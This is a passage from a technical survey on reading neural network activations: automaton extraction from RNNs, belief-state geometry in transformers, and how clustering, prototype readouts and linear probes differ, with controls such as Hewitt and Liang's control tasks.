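Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, tested the hypothesis on 59 regular languages. They kept 1,350 small networks that classified at least 80% of test strings correctly. They ran about 2,000 strings through each network and the correct minimal machine side by side, and labelled every hidden state with the machine's corresponding state. A result counts as perfect if no group of hidden states contains two different labels.

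| Method | Uses the labels | Perfect results |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | yes | 91% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | yes | 74% |
| k-means, 8 clusters per machine state | no | 58% |
| Mean shift, smallest setting | no | 99% |

The last row is misleading because very small clusters are nearly always pure. Mean shift, which groups points around peaks in their density, produced up to 1,500 clusters from about 2,500 points at this setting.

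The k-means result is more informative, but it is not evidence of gaps, since small cells of a smooth cloud can also contain mostly points from one state. DBSCAN tests for gaps more directly because it joins points only through dense areas. At suitable settings it made few errors on at least half of the networks, but it also split the points into many more clusters than k-means did. The study therefore shows that the machine's state is usually decodable, but it gives weaker evidence that each state has its own cluster.

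Some surplus clusters are expected. When Muškardin and colleagues built Elman networks by hand, the hidden state reflected the last transition as well as the current state. For parity, this would give four clusters, because "even after a 0" and "even after a 1" are different points. When a clustering was perfect, minimization removed these duplicates and recovered the correct machine.

Clusters matched the machine's states best in GRUs, whose gates control how much of the old hidden state carries over, and worst in Elman networks that replace tanh with ReLU, whose output has no upper limit. Even with eight clusters per state, the worst k-means result scored 0.67 on a scale from 0, where each cluster contains a single state, to 1, where each cluster mixes all states evenly.

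### Merging states instead of clustering them

A common benchmark is the seven Tomita languages, small regular languages over two symbols. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) uses them to compare k-means with 20 clusters to a method that needs no preset number of states. This second method starts with a tree that has one state for each prefix of the sample strings. It then merges two states if the network accepts both prefixes or rejects both, and if the prefixes' hidden states have a cosine similarity above 0.99. Merging creates loops, which let the machine process strings that were not in the sample.

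With 300 sample strings, both methods recovered the correct machine for the first six languages. The seventh contains strings of *b*s, then *a*s, then *b*s, then *a*s, where any of the four runs may be empty. State merging agreed with the network on 99.6% of test strings and found the exact machine in three of five runs. K-means scored 57.4%, and its machine shrank to one state, which gives every string the same answer. Since the language needs only four states, 20 clusters should have been enough, so either the clusters mixed different states or the votes went wrong. State merging also has an advantage here because it checks the network's output before each merge, while k-means ignores the output when forming clusters.

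Training a network for longer made extraction easier, even when its accuracy was already 100%. For the sixth language, extraction needed far fewer sample strings after 20 passes through the training data than after two. Merrill and Tsilivis suggest that further training increases the weights, which pushes the coordinates towards −1 and 1. In the parity network, doubling the weights from ±3 to ±6 moves the clusters from ±0.995 to ±0.99999. Two networks that give the same answers can therefore differ in how clearly their hidden states form groups.

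### Machines that produce output

A transducer is a finite-state machine that writes symbols as it reads them. Given "run" and tags for the third person singular, it can write "runs". Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, trained Elman networks on such tasks and extracted transducers by clustering the hidden states with k-means. When a cluster has several common transitions for the same symbol, their method fits a classifier to split the cluster instead of keeping only the most common transition.

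For word inflection, the extracted transducers beat an established learning algorithm, OSTIA, in 21 of 22 languages. In nine languages they came within five percentage points of handwritten transducers, which each took about forty hours to write. The extracted transducers were less compact than the handwritten ones. For Cebuano, the two were equally accurate, but the extracted one had 280 states and the handwritten one had 30.

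The method did much worse at turning spelling into pronunciation, with accuracies of 6 to 60%. The letter *c* sounds different in *cat* and *cent*, but a network that reads from left to right must choose the sound before it reaches the next letter. Ginn and colleagues also added a training penalty that encourages finite-state behaviour. Their transducers are useful in themselves but are weaker evidence about networks trained without such a penalty.

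### Kolen's objection

Kolen (1994) argued in *Fool's Gold* that cutting a continuous system into regions can produce a machine that reflects the cuts rather than the system.

Suppose a system's state is a number between 0 and 1. At each step the number doubles and drops its whole part, so 0.2 becomes 0.4, then 0.8, then 0.6. The output is A below one half and B otherwise. The numbers 0.2 and 0.3 both give A, but their successors, 0.4 and 0.6, give A and B. If we divide the states into two regions by output, each region therefore leads to both. Using quarters doesn't help, because the lowest quarter leads equally often to itself and to the next one. However fine the cuts, every cell leads to two cells. A majority vote over each cell's successors would break the ties arbitrarily and produce a deterministic machine. With $2^m$ equal cells, that machine would get the first $m$ outputs right,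 but its later outputs would be no better than chance.

Recurrent networks can also amplify small differences between starting states. Kolen ran a network with three hidden units from 1,000 starting points within 0.01 of each other. Their outputs first differed at the seventh step, and by the fiftieth the points had spread over the network's whole range.

Kolen's other example is a dot on a spinning wheel. An observer notes at regular intervals whether the dot is on the right or the left, which gives a run of *r*s and then a run of *l*s of about the same length. If the observer pools the records of dots with many different speeds, the runs can have any length. No finite-state machine can check that two such runs match, because that takes unlimited counting, but a context-free grammar, which is more powerful, can describe them. If the observer divides the wheel into three regions instead,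 the same motion produces three matching runs, which even a context-free grammar cannot describe.

This example is less worrying for trained classifiers than it looks, because a classifier already has a border between accepting and rejecting. The observer has to choose every cut in the wheel example because the wheel has no output of its own.

### Cuts that follow the network's output

One reply uses Kolen's own definition of a state, in which two hidden states count as the same if they produce the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Blair and Pollack turned this into a procedure that starts with two regions, one where the network accepts and one where it rejects. If an input symbol takes some points of a region to one region and some to another, the procedure splits those points into separate regions. It repeats this as long as any region needs splitting. They proved that if the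 splitting stops, the resulting machine matches the network exactly.

For the parity network, the procedure stops at once because each symbol sends all negative numbers to one side of zero and all positive numbers to the other. This holds for weights of both ±0.9 and ±3, so a network can match a machine exactly even if its hidden states don't form clusters. For the doubling system, the procedure finds 2 regions, then 4, then 8, and never stops.

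In practice, Blair and Pollack had to approximate the regions on a grid. They therefore compared two grids, on the reasoning that a real finite-state machine should stay the same size as the grid gets finer. These are some of the results for networks that had just learned their training strings:

| Tomita language | States, 200 × 200 grid | States, 500 × 500 grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 341 | 881 |
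| 4 | 2,052 | 7,248 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 |
| 7 | 264 | 806 |

Kolen's worry was therefore justified for some networks. A three-state machine can recognize the second language, but apparently no finite-state machine matches the way the network had fitted the training strings. Three of the seven networks still behaved this way after 10,000 passes through the data. The machine extracted from the network for the fourth language shrank from as many as 2,564 states to four in a single pass, although the network's weights moved by only 0.004.

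These networks had only 17 adjustable numbers and small training sets. Merrill and Tsilivis trained larger networks on 100,000 strings per language, and the machines they extracted from strings of 10 symbols agreed with the networks on strings of up to 50. The machine for the doubling system would fail such a test. Agreement on longer strings is good evidence that the machine describes the network's behaviour, although the two could still differ on strings longer than those tested. Noise also limits Kolen's objection. *Correction to Proof* (Casey, 1998) repairs an earlier proof that a network with noise in its hidden state can reliably perform only finite-state computations.

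Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, chose the cuts during extraction rather than in advance. They used L*, an algorithm that learns a machine through two kinds of query. The first is whether a given string belongs to the language, which the method answers by running the network. The second is whether the current machine is correct. Answering this exactly would require comparing the machine with the network on infinitely many strings, so the method compares it with a second machine, built from a coarse partition of the hidden states. If the two machines disagree on a string, running the network on it shows which one is wrong. The method then either corrects the first machine or refines the partition, so it adds cuts only where a disagreement shows they are needed. Its weakness is that it stops when the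 two machines agree, even if both are wrong in the same way.

### When a discrete source does not give clusters

So far, the input has determined the machine's state exactly. A hidden Markov process also has a finite number of states, but at each step it emits a symbol and moves to a new state with fixed probabilities. An observer sees only the symbols, so the best predictor has to track a probability for each hidden state.

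Write these probabilities as a row vector $\eta$, called the belief state, and let entry $(i,j)$ of $T^{(x)}$ be the probability that the process in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to $j$. After symbol $x$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a source repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who starts listening at an unknown point gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. If the first symbol is 0, it was either the fixed 0 (probability 1/3) or a random bit that happened to be 0 (1/6). The next symbol is therefore the fixed 1 with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. A second 0 reveals the position, because only the random bit can come before the fixed 0. From then on the observer always knows the position, so clusters would describe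 the belief states well.

With other sources, an observer never becomes certain of the hidden state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses one such source, Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. A belief state gives each hidden state a probability, and because the three probabilities add up to 1, they can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The possible belief states for Mess3 form a fractal of infinitely many points in this triangle. K-means would divide the fractal into regions, but these would not be states of the source.

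Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol, then fitted a linear regression from its 64-dimensional final activations to the correct belief states. The regression's predictions reproduced the fractal, which was still visible when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, all the predictions collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artifact of the regression.

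For Mess3, however, the belief state is closely tied to the probabilities of the next symbol, so any network that predicts well must contain something similar to it. The two can be distinguished with another source, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if they differ, because many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next symbol. The network's layers together represented all 36 states well, though no single layer did. Distances between the decoded beliefs matched the true distances with an $R^2$ of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions.

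This is good evidence that the network keeps information it will need only later. It is weaker evidence for the geometry, because with 35 or more coordinates a linear regression can usually map 36 distinct points to any positions. A better control would shuffle the positions of the 36 beliefs and check whether the regression fits worse. Shai and colleagues also mention a hand-built transformer that solves this task without representing the beliefs linearly, so the task does not require the linear geometry that training produces.

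### Belief states in pretrained language models

Shai and colleagues studied transformers trained on a single source. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead gave pretrained language models long sequences from hidden Markov processes, without further training. As the sequences lengthened, the models' predictions generally approached those of an ideal observer who had the true probabilities. In Qwen-3-1.7B, a linear probe on the 243 directions in which the hidden states varied most recovered the belief state almost perfectly from layer 1 onward. The fractal appeared again, though with visible noise.

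A decodable belief state did not always affect the output. For a slowly changing source with noisy symbols, probes could decode the belief state in the first three layers, but even replacing the whole activation at the last symbol did not change the prediction as expected, possibly because later layers can still gather the same information from earlier symbols. In OLMo-2-1B, which predicted less well, probes also succeeded but the replacements failed.

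A fractal also doesn't show that a model updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, one symbol at a time. If old symbols have little influence on the current belief, a fixed window of recent ones gives almost the same result. With three symbols, a window of eight allows 6,561 combinations, enough to draw a detailed approximation of a fractal. Dai, Gao and colleagues compared several candidate algorithms in Qwen. The one whose internal values most consistently steered the predictions used a fixed window of only the last four symbols.

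## The geometry each readout needs

Each readout depends on different features of the same set of points, so success or failure with one is a poor guide to the others. A linear regression can recover belief states that form no clusters, and k-means can find clusters of red and blue shapes even when no linear probe can separate the shapes by colour.

### Three conditions

A linear probe for two classes needs one direction $w$ and one threshold, so that $w\cdot h+b$ is positive for one class and negative for the other. In principle, the shape of the cloud of hidden states $h$ doesn't otherwise matter. If an invertible matrix $A$ stretches or mixes the coordinates, a probe with weights $A^{-\top}w$ gives the same answers, because $(A^{-\top}w)\cdot(Ah)=w\cdot h$.

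A tree probe needs a matrix $B$ for which $\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2$ matches the distances in the tree. It can also undo a change of coordinates by an invertible matrix $A$, by using $BA^{-1}$ in place of $B$. The formula uses only differences between words in the same sentence, so adding one random vector to every word in a sentence, with a different vector for each sentence, would not change the tree distances, though it could ruin a linear probe for word class. Conversely, if all nouns shared one point and all verbs another, word class would be perfectly decodable, but the distance between any two nouns would be 0, which is impossible for different words in a tree.

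A nearest-centre code, from k-means or a codebook, needs the differences between groups to dominate the squared distance. Without a trained projection before it, the code cannot undo a change of coordinates. Stretching one coordinate tenfold multiplies its contribution to the squared distance by 100, yet the network's output can stay the same because the next layer's weights can cancel the stretch. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) demonstrates this on a network for small photographs, where stronger distortions of the coordinates changed more of the nearest neighbours while the network computed the same function. Whether activations form clusters therefore depends partly on a choice of coordinates that doesn't affect the output.

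The conditions also come apart in trained networks. Rodríguez-Betancourt and Casasola-Murillo (2026), in *Hypersolid*, trained an image encoder without labels by pushing apart any two activations that came too close. They compared it with other encoders of the same design on ImageNet. The nearest-neighbour test uses the labels of the 200 closest training images:

| Training method | Linear probe | Nearest neighbours |
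|---|---|---|
| SwAV | 66.2% | 50.2% |
| ReSA | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Hypersolid | 55.6% | 51.1% |
| Hypersolid without its length penalty | 60.4% | 47.0% |

SwAV scores more than 10 points higher than Hypersolid with a linear probe but slightly lower with nearest neighbours. Removing Hypersolid's weak penalty on vector length raised its linear-probe score by almost 5 points and lowered its nearest-neighbour score by 4.

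### Two classes and an irrelevant axis

Suppose activations have two coordinates. On the first, class A has mean −1 and class B has mean +1, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second coordinate is independent of the class and follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5.

A linear probe gives the second coordinate zero weight and thresholds the first at 0. Each class mean is two standard deviations from the threshold, so the probe classifies 97.7% of points correctly.

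K-means with two centres splits the data to remove as much variance as possible. The variance is 1.25 on the first axis and 25 on the second, or 26.25 in total. Cutting the first axis at 0 removes only about 1.0, while cutting the second removes 15.9. K-means therefore cuts the second axis, and its code carries no information about the class, however much data it has.

Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives both a variance of 1. A cut on the class axis now removes 0.81 of variance and a cut on the irrelevant axis removes 0.64, so k-means finds the classes and its code is also right 97.7% of the time. The cut on the class axis removes more because points in two separate clusters lie closer to their cluster's centre than points in the two halves of a bell curve lie to the centre of their half.

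Whitening does this for any number of correlated coordinates. It subtracts the mean $\mu$ and multiplies by the inverse square root of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$h'=\Sigma^{-1/2}(h-\mu).$$

Every direction then has variance 1. *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* (2026) applies this step to a language model's activations before running k-means. It keeps only the 256 highest-variance directions out of 768 and adds a small constant to each variance so that directions with almost no variance aren't scaled up too much.

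Whitening helps when high-variance directions are irrelevant, but it can also hide groups that are separated along those directions. Suppose ten tight groups lie evenly spaced along one axis with 100 times the variance of a second, smooth axis. K-means with ten centres finds them. After whitening, the two axes have equal variance, and k-means gets a lower error by merging the groups into five pairs and splitting each pair in half along the second axis. Merging adds back only 3% of the first axis's variance, while splitting removes 64% of the second's.

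### Shared means, dominant coordinates and length

Activations often lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measures this by averaging a model's activations for each token type. In GPT-2, the centre of these averages is 35 units from the origin in the earliest layer and 379 in the last. The averages typically lie about 0.8 times that distance from the centre in the earliest layer and 0.3 times in the last.

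A shared mean makes all vectors look alike under cosine similarity. If two vectors consist of the same mean plus unrelated parts $r$ times as long as the mean, their cosine is about $1/(1+r^2)$, which is 0.61 for $r=0.8$ and 0.92 for $r=0.3$. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), random pairs of GPT-2 vectors had an average cosine of 0.997, and whitening brought the average close to zero in all seven models tested. Euclidean k-means avoids this problem because subtracting one vector from another cancels the mean.

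Subtracting the mean is usually harmless, but it can change a result. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compares survey data with the distances between a language model's activations for different demographic groups. Subtracting the mean raised the overall correlation from 0.19 to 0.30 but lowered it within each of the three types of group tested, and the study depended on those within-type comparisons.

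A single coordinate can also dominate. In almost every layer of the speech model wav2vec 2.0, *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) found one coordinate whose mean exceeded the next highest by several orders of magnitude. A constant offset would affect cosines but not distances, but such coordinates also tend to vary a lot. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and the other 767 have standard deviations of 1, the large one accounts for 93% of the average squared distance, so k-means groups points mostly by that coordinate.

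It is tempting to blame large, nearly equal vector lengths for codebook collapse. Length by itself can't cause it. Multiplying the data and the codebook by the same number $c$ multiplies every distance by $c$,

$$\lVert ch-ce_j\rVert=c\,\lVert h-e_j\rVert,$$

so each vector keeps its nearest code. Even a codebook on the wrong scale need not collapse. Take four codes of length 1 pointing north, east, south and west, and vectors of length 1,000 pointing in all directions. Each code gets a quarter of them.

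If all the vectors instead point within a degree of north-north-east, the north code wins every one, whatever their length. A moving average then pulls that code into the data, and the other three never win again. A shared direction and a badly placed starting codebook are therefore likelier causes of collapse than length. Subtracting the mean, or starting the codes at randomly chosen activations, addresses both. (In quantizers trained by gradient descent, scale can still matter indirectly, because it changes the size of the commitment loss relative to other terms. Liu's probe rescales its vectors to length 1, so their original length can hardly explain its early collapses.)

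### Effective dimension and averaging

The participation ratio measures how many directions contribute substantially to the variance. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$th principal direction,

$$D=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

The ratio equals the number of directions if they all have the same variance. The cloud with two axes has a ratio of 1.1 before rescaling and 2 afterwards, and the 768 coordinates, one of which dominates, have a ratio of only 1.16.

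When the ratio is low, the other directions can still carry information. In the example with two classes, all the information about the class is in the direction that contributes 5% of the variance. A high ratio is a problem for codebooks, because halving the typical distance to the nearest code in $D$ dimensions takes about $2^D$ times as many codes, or 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions.

Researchers often average activations across the tokens of a clip or sentence before reading them, which changes the geometry. If the noise is independent across tokens, averaging $T$ tokens shrinks it by a factor of $\sqrt T$. A signal shared equally by all the tokens keeps its size, so it becomes easier to read. A signal in only one token shrinks by a factor of $T$, so its signal-to-noise ratio falls by a factor of $\sqrt T$. In a V-JEPA 2 clip with 2,048 tokens, a single-token signal of ten noise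 standard deviations falls to 0.22 standard deviations of the averaged noise.

Averaging can also erase groups. Suppose every token in a set of photographs falls into a tight "grass" cluster or a tight "sky" cluster. Each photograph's average lies on the line between the two clusters, at a point set by its proportion of sky, so photographs with all proportions of sky fill the line without forming groups. Averaging also preserves the mean shared by all tokens while shrinking their deviations from it. If each token's deviation is as long as the mean, the average of 100 independent tokens has a deviation only a tenth as long, and cosines rise from 0.5 between tokens to 0.99 between averages.

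### When prototypes work

A prototype readout uses labels to place its centres, so it avoids the wrong cut k-means makes. It averages the activations of a few labelled examples per class and assigns each new activation to the nearest average. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, tested this on a frozen image network with pairs of categories it had never trained on, such as coatis and numbats. The readout was 98.6% accurate with five example images per category and 92.0% accurate with one. On raw pixels or an untrained network, its accuracy was about 50 to 65%.

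They also derived a formula that predicts the errors. For test images of category $a$, when the alternative is $b$ and there are $m$ examples of each, the main terms of the signal-to-noise ratio are

$$\mathrm{SNR}_a=\frac12\cdot\frac{S+\left(R_b^2/R_a^2-1\right)/m}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{D_a m}+\dfrac{O_b}{m}+O_a}}.$$

The predicted error rate is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies above this number.

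- The signal $S$ is the squared distance between the true centres, divided by $R_a^2$, the average squared distance of category $a$'s activations from their own centre.
- The bias, $R_b^2/R_a^2-1$, is negative if $a$ is more spread out than $b$. An average of a few scattered examples tends to land far from the true centre, so members of the wider category often end up closer to the other prototype. With one example each, the network recognized prairie gentians 87% of the time when the alternative was plumbago, but plumbago only 44% of the time when the alternative was prairie gentian.
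- $D_a$ is the participation ratio within category $a$. In few dimensions, the distance to a noisy prototype varies a lot from image to image. In many dimensions, the variations cancel out.
- The overlaps $O_a$ and $O_b$ measure how much each category varies along the line between the centres. If $v_a$ is the variance of $a$ along that line, $O_a=S\,v_a/R_a^2$.

More examples shrink every error term except $O_a$. In the limit, the ratio becomes half the distance between the centres divided by the standard deviation along the line joining them. For the two classes at −1 and +1, that is 1/0.5 = 2, which again gives 97.7% accuracy. With five examples per class, the formula predicts 57% on the original axes and 95% after rescaling. These two figures are rough because the formula is meant for many dimensions, but they show that an irrelevant axis hurts a prototype readout when examples are scarce.

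Even exact prototypes can fail where a linear probe succeeds. In this example, the centres stay at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), but both classes vary with a standard deviation of 5 along the rising diagonal and only 0.1 along the falling one. The prototype readout's boundary is perpendicular to the line between the centres, and it classifies 61% of points correctly. A linear probe can use the falling diagonal, along which the centres are 14 standard deviations apart, and makes practically no errors.

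Overlap is the main source of error in large models as well. *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2026) applied prototypes to 36 frozen vision, audio and language models. With the largest DINOv3 image model, prototypes sorted photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories with 85.5% accuracy. Randomly rotating each category's activations around the category's own centre, which kept the centres and the amount of spread but changed its direction, raised accuracy to 100%. The errors therefore came from the direction of the spread rather than its amount. Categories varied mostly towards a few similar categories, as leopards do towards jaguars.

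The size of the spread alone is therefore a poor predictor of prototype accuracy. In the Qwen3 language models, the spread relative to the centre's length grew slightly from the smallest model to the largest, while prototype accuracy rose from 41% to 57%.

### Testing whether clusters exist

A test for clusters needs reference data without groups for comparison. The gap statistic, as *A Data-Driven Approach to Estimating the Number of Clusters in Hierarchical Clustering* (2016) presents it, compares the logarithm of the within-cluster total $W_k$ with its average on such data:

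$$\mathrm{Gap}(k)=\mathbb E^*[\log W_k]-\log W_k.$$

The gap statistic method selects the smallest number of clusters $k$ for which $\mathrm{Gap}(k)\ge\mathrm{Gap}(k+1)-s_{k+1}$, where $s_{k+1}$ is the standard error of the reference average. The reference points usually come from a uniform distribution over a box whose sides match the range of the data along each coordinate or principal direction.

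The box can be a misleading reference. In the rescaled example, k-means finds the two classes, but the gap statistic gives a single group for a sample of 1,000 points. This is because splitting the points in two leaves 59% of their total squared distance, while splitting an evenly filled box leaves about 49%. *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function* (2011) cites reports that the statistic also tends to give too many clusters, and that it can fail when clusters differ in density.

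A Gaussian cloud with the same mean and covariance as the data is a stricter reference, since it has the same wide and narrow directions but no groups. In the rescaled example, splitting this cloud in two leaves 68% of the variance within the halves. Splitting the real points leaves 59%, a gap far larger than chance would explain, so this comparison detects the groups. On the original axes, it doesn't detect them. Both figures are 39%, because k-means never splits the points along the class axis.

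*Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (Quigley, 2026) turns this comparison into a general procedure. The procedure computes a statistic on the data and on ten matched Gaussian samples, and counts a difference as evidence of structure if it exceeds about three standard deviations of the samples' values. For 2,000 words from GloVe or Word2Vec, two older collections of word vectors with 300 coordinates, the estimated dimension around each point was 26 to 27, compared with 61 to 71 for the Gaussian samples. When Quigley retrained such vectors on text with its words shuffled, at most 13% of this gap remained, so most of it comes from which words occur together.

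If there are about as many points as coordinates, the procedure's covariance estimate is unreliable and its samples occupy fewer dimensions than the data. Quigley therefore checks that the samples reproduce the data's participation ratio. Two random subsets of the same words also differed by three standard deviations, and Quigley treats results within about seven standard deviations as provisional.

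Data can differ from a Gaussian without having clusters. A curved sheet of points has a low local dimension but no gaps, and heavy-tailed data would also fail the comparison. A more direct check is to project activations not used in the clustering onto the line between two cluster centres and look for a dip in density between them. In the rescaled example, the density halfway between the classes is 27% of its peak, whereas a Gaussian's density is highest at that point.

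### What makes activations form groups

Training a classifier for long enough can make its activations form groups. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) studied image classifiers that were trained further after they got every training example right. The last-layer activations of each class shrank towards a single point, and the class means moved to equal distances and angles from one another. The output weights lined up with those means, so the network in effect assigned each input to the class with the nearest mean. This state is called neural collapse, and in it a linear probe, a prototype readout and k-means all give the same answer.

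The usual measure of the shrinkage, which *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) also uses, is

$$\mathrm{NC1}=\frac{\mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)}{C},$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within classes, $\Sigma_B$ the covariance of the $C$ class means and † the pseudoinverse. The pseudoinverse ignores directions in which the means don't differ. For the two classes with the irrelevant axis, NC1 is 0.125 whether that axis has a spread of 5 or 5,000, so a low value does not guarantee that k-means will find the classes. *Topological Neural Collapse* also reports that another measure of the variation within classes rose during training while NC1 fell.

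Collapse is far from universal. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that the variance within classes is about a ten-thousandth of the variance between them on handwritten digits, but exceeds it on a subset of ImageNet. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual number of training steps on two image and two text datasets. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that networks can collapse on training images without collapsing on test images. This matters for frozen models because researchers mostly probe them with new inputs.

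The activation function can create groups too. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, trained autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct their input, with two versions of tanh. The ordinary version acts on each coordinate separately. It turns (3, 2) into (0.995, 0.964), which moves the vector's direction from 34° to 44°, almost onto the diagonal. The other version shortens the whole vector and keeps its direction. On the same data and task, activations tended to gather around directions set by the coordinate axes with the ordinary version but stayed continuous with the other.

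So some discrete structure in activations may come from the network's building blocks instead of its data. Bird's networks were small and had no other components that favour particular directions, which isolates the effect but leaves its size in ordinary networks unknown. A control in *Flat oceans* (2026) also suggests that building blocks matter. Digit classifiers with three common coordinate-wise functions showed signs of collapse, and one without any such function did not show comparable concentration. However, removing the function also makes the network linear, which limits how well it can separate the classes.

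### Training towards a smooth cloud

Some training methods discourage separate groups of activations. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, train an encoder to give similar activations to different views of the same image, while a second term pushes the overall distribution towards an isotropic Gaussian. This distribution has the same variance in every direction, is densest in the middle and has no gaps. The term projects activations onto many random directions and penalizes each projection for departing from a standard bell curve. A linear probe on a frozen LeJEPA encoder still reached 79% on ImageNet.

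Their argument for the round cloud is based on how probes learn. When a linear probe fits its weights by least squares, the uncertainty of each weight is inversely proportional to the variance of the data along its direction. Two directions with variances of 1.9 and 0.1 have a total uncertainty proportional to 1/1.9 + 1/0.1 = 10.5, compared with 2 if both variances are 1. But this greater uncertainty in the weights does not increase the prediction error on new data of the same kind. The more uncertain weight multiplies a coordinate that varies less, so the two directions add equally to the error, and the total is the same for both clouds.

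Balestriero and LeCun also prove that, for at least one task, a probe with a penalty on large weights does worse when the variances are unequal. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, object that this is a worst case, and that real tasks may depend mostly on the directions with high variance.

They also show that LeJEPA does not produce the isotropic Gaussian activations it is designed to produce. They adjusted batches of 256 activations to minimize the penalty while confining them to 32 of 64 dimensions, and the underlying test still accepted 90% of these batches as isotropic Gaussian. In trained encoders, the participation ratio stayed well below the number of dimensions. Ambiguous images got shorter vectors than clear ones, whereas length and direction would be independent in an isotropic Gaussian. When they replaced the penalty with one that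 allows this dependence, ImageNet accuracy for a mid-sized encoder rose from 72.1% to 75.5%.

So although linear readout can work without gaps in principle, LeJEPA's 79% is weaker evidence than it first appears that it does in practice. But unequal variances don't show that LeJEPA's activations form groups, and comparing them with a matched Gaussian would help settle whether they do.

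## Separating what the model holds from what the probe learns

A probe that scores 97% on held-out data can predict the labels, but its accuracy may come more from the probe or the data than from the network. Since 2018, researchers have developed several controls to distinguish these sources. They disagree about some of these controls, including whether to use a weak or a strong probe.

### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

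In 1965, Thomas Cover published an exact count of the labellings that a hyperplane can separate. A linear probe with two classes has one weight per coordinate and a bias, which makes $D$ adjustable numbers. There are $2^N$ ways to label $N$ points A or B, and the probe can fit

$$C(N,D)=2\sum_{k=0}^{D-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

of them perfectly, provided the points are in general position (in a plane, this means that no three lie on a line). For four points in a plane, $D$ is 3 and the count is 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the labellings that give opposite corners the same label. The mathematics is much older than neural networks. Cover and Efron trace the theorem behind it to Steiner, who proved it in two and three dimensions in 1826.

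Many language models have activations with 4,096 coordinates, so $D$ is 4,097. A linear probe can then fit every labelling of 4,097 points and exactly half the labellings of 8,194 points. The fraction it can fit drops abruptly around 8,194 points. By the bell-curve approximation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, the probe can fit all except about four in a million labellings of 7,800 points, but only about six in a million labellings of 8,600 points.

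A researcher with 5,000 labelled activations should therefore expect a perfect fit even if the labels are coin flips. Testing on held-out data will detect this problem, because a probe fitted to coin flips does no better than chance on new points, but it won't detect a shortcut that works equally well on the training and test data, such as recognizing individual words.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang measured how accurate a probe can be by memorizing words in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). For part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, they gave each word one random tag and used it wherever the word occurred. If *dog* gets the tag for past-tense verbs, every *dog* in the training and test text has that tag. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. The highest possible accuracy is roughly the share of test words that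 also occur in the training text.

They also probed for each word's head in the dependency tree. In that control task, each word always points to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last one, and chance decides which. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. For ELMo's first layer, the results in percent were:

| Task and probe | Real | Control | Selectivity |
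|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Parts of speech, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Heads, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Heads, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

For parts of speech, adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the probe raises accuracy by only 0.1 points, but it also lets the probe memorize nearly all the tags when the tags are random. The most popular way to restrain probes was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training. Dropout did little to prevent this memorization, and shrinking the hidden layer worked much better.

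Cover's count does not rule out 71% accuracy on random tags, even though ELMo's activations have only 1,024 coordinates and the training text has about 950,000 words. The count treats the label of each point as independent, but in the control task all occurrences of *dog* share a tag. Their activations are probably also similar, so they behave more like one point than like thousands.

The control is informative because it preserves this shortcut. If Hewitt and Liang had drawn a new random tag for every occurrence, no probe could have done better on new text than guessing the most common tag, and every probe would have looked highly selective. A good control keeps the shortcuts available in the real task and removes only the relationship being tested.

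### A control for position in a chain of reasoning

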